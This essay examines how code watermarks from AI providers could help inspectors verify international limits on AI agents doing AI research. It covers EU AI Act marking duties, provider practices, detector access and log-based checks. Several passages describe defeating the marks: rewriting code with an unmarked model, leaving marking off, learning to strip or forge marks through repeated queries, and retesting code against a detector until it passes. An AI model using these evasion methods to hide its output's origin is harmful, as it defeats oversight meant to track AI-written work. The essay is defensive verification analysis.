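Research on verifying AI agreements has mostly focused on chips and people. Neither Scher and Thiergart nor Baker and colleagues include code watermarking among the main methods they propose.

Scher and Thiergart consider three goals: locating AI chips, checking that known chips aren't carrying out a large training run, and checking that tests of a model are genuine. Besides secure hardware and repeated work, they suggest physical inspections, tracking chips from the factory, and limiting how much data can flow between groups of chips. Their goals differ greatly from limiting agents. A tight data limit, for example, would make large-scale training inefficient, but they designed it so that the same chips could still generate text, including code, efficiently.

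They also suggest training AI systems to refuse to break international agreements. A model could perhaps refuse to do research without a mark or a label, but the laboratory would train the model, so the inspector would again have to check which model was running.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features built into chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think the technical layers can probably be bypassed until research advances considerably, but the layers that depend on people could start sooner. The human layers would also suit the switch-off problem, because an inspector can't see what a software setting was in the past, but the engineers who run the models would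 probably know if someone had changed it. How well this works depends on how many people know and how loyal they are.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban dangerous research, limit the computing power used for training, track chips and check how they are used. Its summary does not mention watermarks. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines which approaches could work and what political barriers they face. Its 27 authors include Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage, who also worked on the other proposals, so these reports are not entirely independent.

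*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) comes closest to discussing a limit on agents. It mentions that nations might prohibit the use of AI in AI research that could trigger uncontrolled development. It leaves how to detect violations to future work, but suggests that licences built into hardware might be able to detect unauthorised code when a model runs. Like most of the other technical proposals, this would monitor the machine while the model is working, so it would not depend on finding a trace in the code months later.

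## Watermarks applied by outside model providers

A laboratory that rents a model over the internet can't turn off the watermark in its own configuration, because the provider samples the text before sending it. Several large providers began adding watermarks in 2026 to comply with a new European law. The law does not require them to mark source code, and providers differ in how much they do beyond what it requires.

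### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can read and to give people a way to detect the mark. Providers are companies and other bodies that develop an AI system and sell it or put it to use under their own name. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December. Regulators can fine a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

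Companies can show that they comply by signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Signatories promise to put an imperceptible watermark in text of 200 tokens or more. The drafters considered this the shortest length at which current methods are basically reliable, and they expect the limit to fall. A twelve-line commit of about 120 tokens would therefore be exempt even if it were prose.

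### Why the duty leaves out code

In December 2025, the first draft of the Code, in the European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), left the treatment of source code undecided and included a request for advice on feasible ways to mark it. The July 2026 guidelines entirely excluded source code from the marking duty. The exclusion covers anything written in a programming, scripting, markup, query or configuration language for a computer to process. It can also cover comments that form an integral part of the code, where a watermark often has the most room.

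The European Commission reasons that Article 50(2) exists to protect people from deception, so it doesn't target content that people are not meant to interpret or act on. The article doesn't cover an agent's intermediate reasoning either.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules. A provider that marks code is therefore probably doing so by choice and could stop without breaking the law.

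### Does the duty apply inside a laboratory?

The Act can apply to a company that builds an AI system only for its own use. In one example from the guidelines, a company that builds a chatbot in-house and puts it into service for its own staff is a provider. However, several exclusions would probably exempt an AI laboratory from marking most of what its own agents write.

The Act does not apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development, or to their output. This exemption might cover a coding agent built only for the laboratory's researchers, but it would not cover one that the laboratory also sells. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. This second exemption could cover much of the work on a newly trained model, the kind a waiting period would restrict.

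Even a system that the Act covers may not need to mark its output if that output is strictly technical, only a limited group of professionals sees it, and nobody intends it to leave the company. Experiment notes and internal documentation fit this description fairly well. Source code is excluded whether or not it meets these conditions. A laboratory could therefore leave output from its internal agents unmarked and still comply with European law. The duty doesn't apply to a laboratory outside Europe if nobody uses its output there.

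### What the providers mark

Anthropic does much more than the law requires, applying its watermark worldwide to all text from supported models. This includes text written through Claude Code, its coding agent, and through its API, which lets customers' software call the model. It also marks text when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Code is watermarked too, but it carries less of the mark than prose does.

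United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* notes that the Act doesn't require Anthropic to mark answers written for people in Singapore or São Paulo. Anthropic says it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region and is still evaluating other approaches. Inspectors outside Europe would therefore be relying on a worldwide watermark that Anthropic might restrict once it can.

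OpenAI has taken a narrower approach, announcing in October 2026 that over the following weeks it would mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, for users in the EU. Rijo reports that the company did not define "eligible" and chose not to make marking a global default. API customers anywhere can turn on the watermark for selected models, but it is off by default. OpenAI is also preparing watermarking for models offered through its cloud partners.

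It is unclear whether Codex's watermark covers code files. *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (Bonk, 2026) reports that it does, but *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) mentions only "ChatGPT and Codex text", and OpenAI itself refers to text. "Codex text" could mean only the prose Codex writes, such as plans and summaries of its changes. The Commission excludes source code, so OpenAI has no obvious legal reason to mark it. An inspector should therefore assume that Codex's code files are unmarked unless OpenAI confirms otherwise.

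Google, Meta and Microsoft have also agreed to the Code, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*. Google already uses SynthID on most of the text its models generate, but it is unclear whether this includes code written through its developer services.

### Who may use the detectors

Anthropic's detector is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply to use it. So can some companies that need to check their own Claude output. OpenAI approves access for researchers and expert organisations case by case. An inspector working under an international agreement doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups, although a European regulator would.

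The European Commission's Code lets signatories restrict detectors for ordinary text in this way because the results can mislead people, but they must still give regulators free access with no limit on requests. The Code also lets anyone who tests a text ask for a digitally signed result that includes a hash of the text, the time and the detector used, so an inspector could show both sides exactly what she had tested. A provider that replaces its detector must ensure that the new one can read older marks, which matters when the code being inspected was written years earlier.

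Neither company's watermark identifies the user. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it found an OpenAI mark, not the user's prompts or conversations. Under the guidelines, the duty concerns how content was made, not who made it, and providers should not process information about the creator to meet it. Giving each customer a separate key, so that an inspector could trace code to a laboratory, might therefore conflict with European data protection rules if the customer is an individual.

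Signatories must also make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They could, for example, run a shared service or add a public signal that shows which detector to use. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the Commission, suggests a central verifier that would pass each text to every participating provider. This would be convenient for an inspector, but each extra detector, like each extra key, would add false alarms.

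### What makes an outside provider useful

The claim that watermarking could work only through outside providers depends on who controls the software that picks the tokens. An inspected party that buys from a separate company may still control that software.

The inspected party must also lack a comparable model of its own. Otherwise it could use the provider's model for the work it is willing to declare and its own model for the rest. Even a weaker model might be able to remove the mark by thoroughly rewriting code that it could not have written from scratch, because rewriting a function is usually easier than solving the original problem.

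The provider has to be independent of the inspected laboratory and willing to help the inspector. If the laboratory owns the provider or accounts for much of its revenue, the provider might quietly leave the laboratory's output unmarked or decline to answer questions about it.

The customer must not be able to turn off marking. OpenAI's API does not meet this requirement, since marking is off by default. Anthropic offers no setting to turn marking off, but for six of its older models the mark may be unreliable when the customer changes the temperature or a similar setting. An agreement could require the laboratory to use only newer models or keep the default settings, but someone would have to check that it complied.

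Customers may also learn to defeat the watermark by studying the model's answers. According to the United Nations University, researchers at ETH Zurich sent many requests to watermarked models and worked out enough of the pattern to remove or forge the marks. They succeeded more than 80% of the time and spent less than $50 on queries. The researchers did not attack Claude's or OpenAI's current services, so those figures may not apply to them. Still, a customer who already sends millions of requests has many answers to study, and its ordinary use of the model would hide the attempt.

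Finally, the inspector needs a detector that works on the code in question and that she can use without exposing the laboratory's secrets. If the outside provider is a competitor, the laboratory would object to uploading its training code to the provider's website. The Code allows providers to supply a detector as software that runs on the user's computer, which would be better for inspections. It also requires online detectors to delete each text as soon as the test ends, but a laboratory with valuable code might not want to rely on that.

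The word "only" in the claim is slightly too strong. Secure hardware, or an independent company running the laboratory's model, could also take the token-picking software out of the laboratory's control. Neither would help if the laboratory kept another copy of the model elsewhere. The inspected party must not control token selection in any model good enough for the work, and renting a model from an outside provider is the most common way to arrange this.

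### A frontier laboratory that sells its own models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google watermark at least some of the text they sell to others, but their own researchers don't depend on an outside provider and can run the models internally without a watermark. The commercial watermarks may help people inspect these companies' customers while revealing little about the companies themselves.

Watermarks from outside providers are especially poorly suited to a waiting period like the one Amodei promised. In the first two weeks after training, the developer may be the only organisation that can run the new model, so no outside provider could mark its output. An agreement could require the developer to use a competitor's marked models for its research during that time, but the inspector would then have to verify that the developer was not using its own model.

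This is a serious limitation, because an agreement to slow automated AI research would presumably apply first to the laboratories with the strongest models.

### A smaller laboratory that rents a model

Suppose a 40-engineer company in Paris trains specialised models and uses Claude Code to write most of its software. It can't train a model comparable to Claude, and Anthropic marks Claude's output without asking the customer. If the company agreed to use no other models and the inspector had access to Anthropic's detector, watermarking could provide useful evidence.

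The same company could avoid marks on output from OpenAI's API just by leaving the default setting unchanged. The agreement would have to require the company to opt in to marking, and OpenAI would have to tell the inspector when marking had been on. If the company moved its engineers to an office outside the EU, their Codex output might not be marked.

Anthropic's plan to let some companies test their own output could also cause a problem, because a company under inspection could keep editing and retesting agents' code until the code passed. The agreement should therefore not give the company access to the detector, even if it has an ordinary business reason to use it.

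The inspector could then estimate the minimum share of the code written by the provider's agents. In the earlier example, where the detector flagged 155 of 1,000 commits, the estimate was 50%, give or take 8 percentage points. If the agreement caps agents' work at 40%, that estimate would be good evidence of a violation, provided the error rates are right and the marked commits are not mostly engineers' work that Claude tidied.

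If the estimate were 20%, however, she could not conclude that the company had kept to the cap, because its agents might have written another 40% with an unmarked model. The watermark sets only a lower limit on how much agents wrote, so it can help show that a customer broke a cap but not that the customer kept to it. To rule out unmarked models, the inspector would have to examine the company's computers and its accounts with other providers.

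### A state that relies on a foreign provider

A state may have capable researchers and data centres but no frontier model of its own. If its institutes rent a model from a company abroad, that company is likely to be independent of them. Whether the company helps the inspector may depend on its own government, which could order it to cooperate, forbid it from doing so, or ask it to secretly pass on what it learns.

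The state would also have good reason to distrust a test run by a company that may be from a rival country. A design like VOW would let the inspector check the provider's answers, but the agreement would still need a rule for what happens if the provider refuses to answer.

The state's institutes could also switch to a comparable model without a watermark if a company in a country outside the agreement sells one. To prevent this, the agreement would have to include nearly every country with a strong commercial model.

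But a cooperative provider could also refuse to carry out restricted research or limit how many tokens it sells to the state's institutes. These measures would take effect before an agent wrote any code, while a watermark provides evidence only afterwards. To refuse restricted research, the provider would have to recognise it, which is difficult when an engineer splits a project into small, ordinary-looking tasks. A token limit avoids that difficulty but would also restrict harmless uses.

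### A team that can run open-weight models

A team that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers controls how that model picks its tokens. Puccetti says open-weight models are an additional challenge for marking because individuals can retrain them, and that several perform comparably to closed ones. If the best rented model is much better than the open ones, a team that uses an open model to avoid watermarks would get slower or worse results. That might discourage some evasion, but the effect would weaken whenever a better open model came out.

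European law doesn't close this gap. A complete AI system under an open-source licence still has to comply with Article 50, but someone who releases only a model has no duty to mark its output. The European Commission encourages them to do so anyway. A team that builds its own coding agent around the model could become a provider, but the exclusions for source code and research would still apply.

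Even a team that wanted to cooperate would have to give the inspector a working detector. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text*, the guide to Google's published version of the watermark, explains that each configuration needs a detector trained to recognise it, so detectors for commercial services would not work on the team's code.

Open-weight models also weaken the case for provider watermarks in the Paris company example. The company can use Claude for the difficult work, then have a downloaded model rewrite the code without the watermark. Checking the rewritten code takes effort, but the downloaded model doesn't need to be able to solve the original problem.

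### Would the provider's logs be better evidence?

A provider's log could record which account requested a change, when, and from which model, even for a one-token fix. If the log also included the request, reviewers could often tell whether the model had written a function or only tidied one an engineer had pasted in. The watermark adds little where such a log is complete and available.

Even billing records could help an inspector. Suppose a laboratory declares that agents wrote 1,000 commits in a year, and an agent typically uses about 100,000 tokens per commit. The laboratory should have bought roughly 100 million tokens for this work. If it bought a billion, it would have to explain the rest. It might have a good explanation, such as failed attempts or a customer-support chatbot, but the inspector could ask for one without looking at any code.

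Puccetti expects schools to increasingly use closed AI systems whose logs teachers can see, because logs make detection more certain. This is only partly encouraging for inspections, because a school can require students to use one system during an exam, while a laboratory can use many systems over several years.

The best argument for watermarks is that a log may no longer exist when an inspector needs it. Under the European Commission's Code, logging is optional and not sufficient by itself. Signatories that use it may record only the model's output, must let customers control what is kept and for how long, and must delete the record once it has served its purpose. A laboratory that expected an inspection could choose the shortest period available. An agreement could require providers to keep fuller records for longer, but customers would object to having years of confidential work stored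 on another company's servers.

Logs can also be hard to search. An engineer might use a personal account, or the laboratory might buy access through a contractor. A search of the laboratory's own account would then find nothing, and searching every customer's records would be a serious invasion of privacy. The same detector can find a watermark no matter whose account produced the code.

Legal reach is a weaker argument for watermarks than it first appears, because the key usually stays with the provider even though the mark travels with the code. A government that can stop a provider from handing over its logs can probably also stop it from running the detector. The advantage of a watermark is that the provider could deposit a copy of the detector with the inspectors when the agreement takes effect, and this copy would contain nothing about its customers. The Code offers a limited precedent,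 since a signatory that stops offering its own detector without a replacement must make it available to the authorities. A deposited copy would need strong protection against forgers.

Inspectors could get the most from watermarks by using them to check whether the provider's logs are complete. Suppose an inspector sets aside every commit that matches the provider's log for the laboratory's account, leaving 500 that the laboratory says people wrote. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector should flag about five of these if people wrote them all. If it flags 30 and the detection rate is 30%, about 86 of the 500 were probably written at least partly with the provider's model, with a range of roughly 50 to 120 from sampling error alone.

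Some of those commits may contain code that an engineer copied from the internet, so the result doesn't prove that the laboratory hid an account. But it gives the inspector a reason to ask the provider to search its other records for the 30 flagged commits, which is much narrower than asking to see every customer's work.
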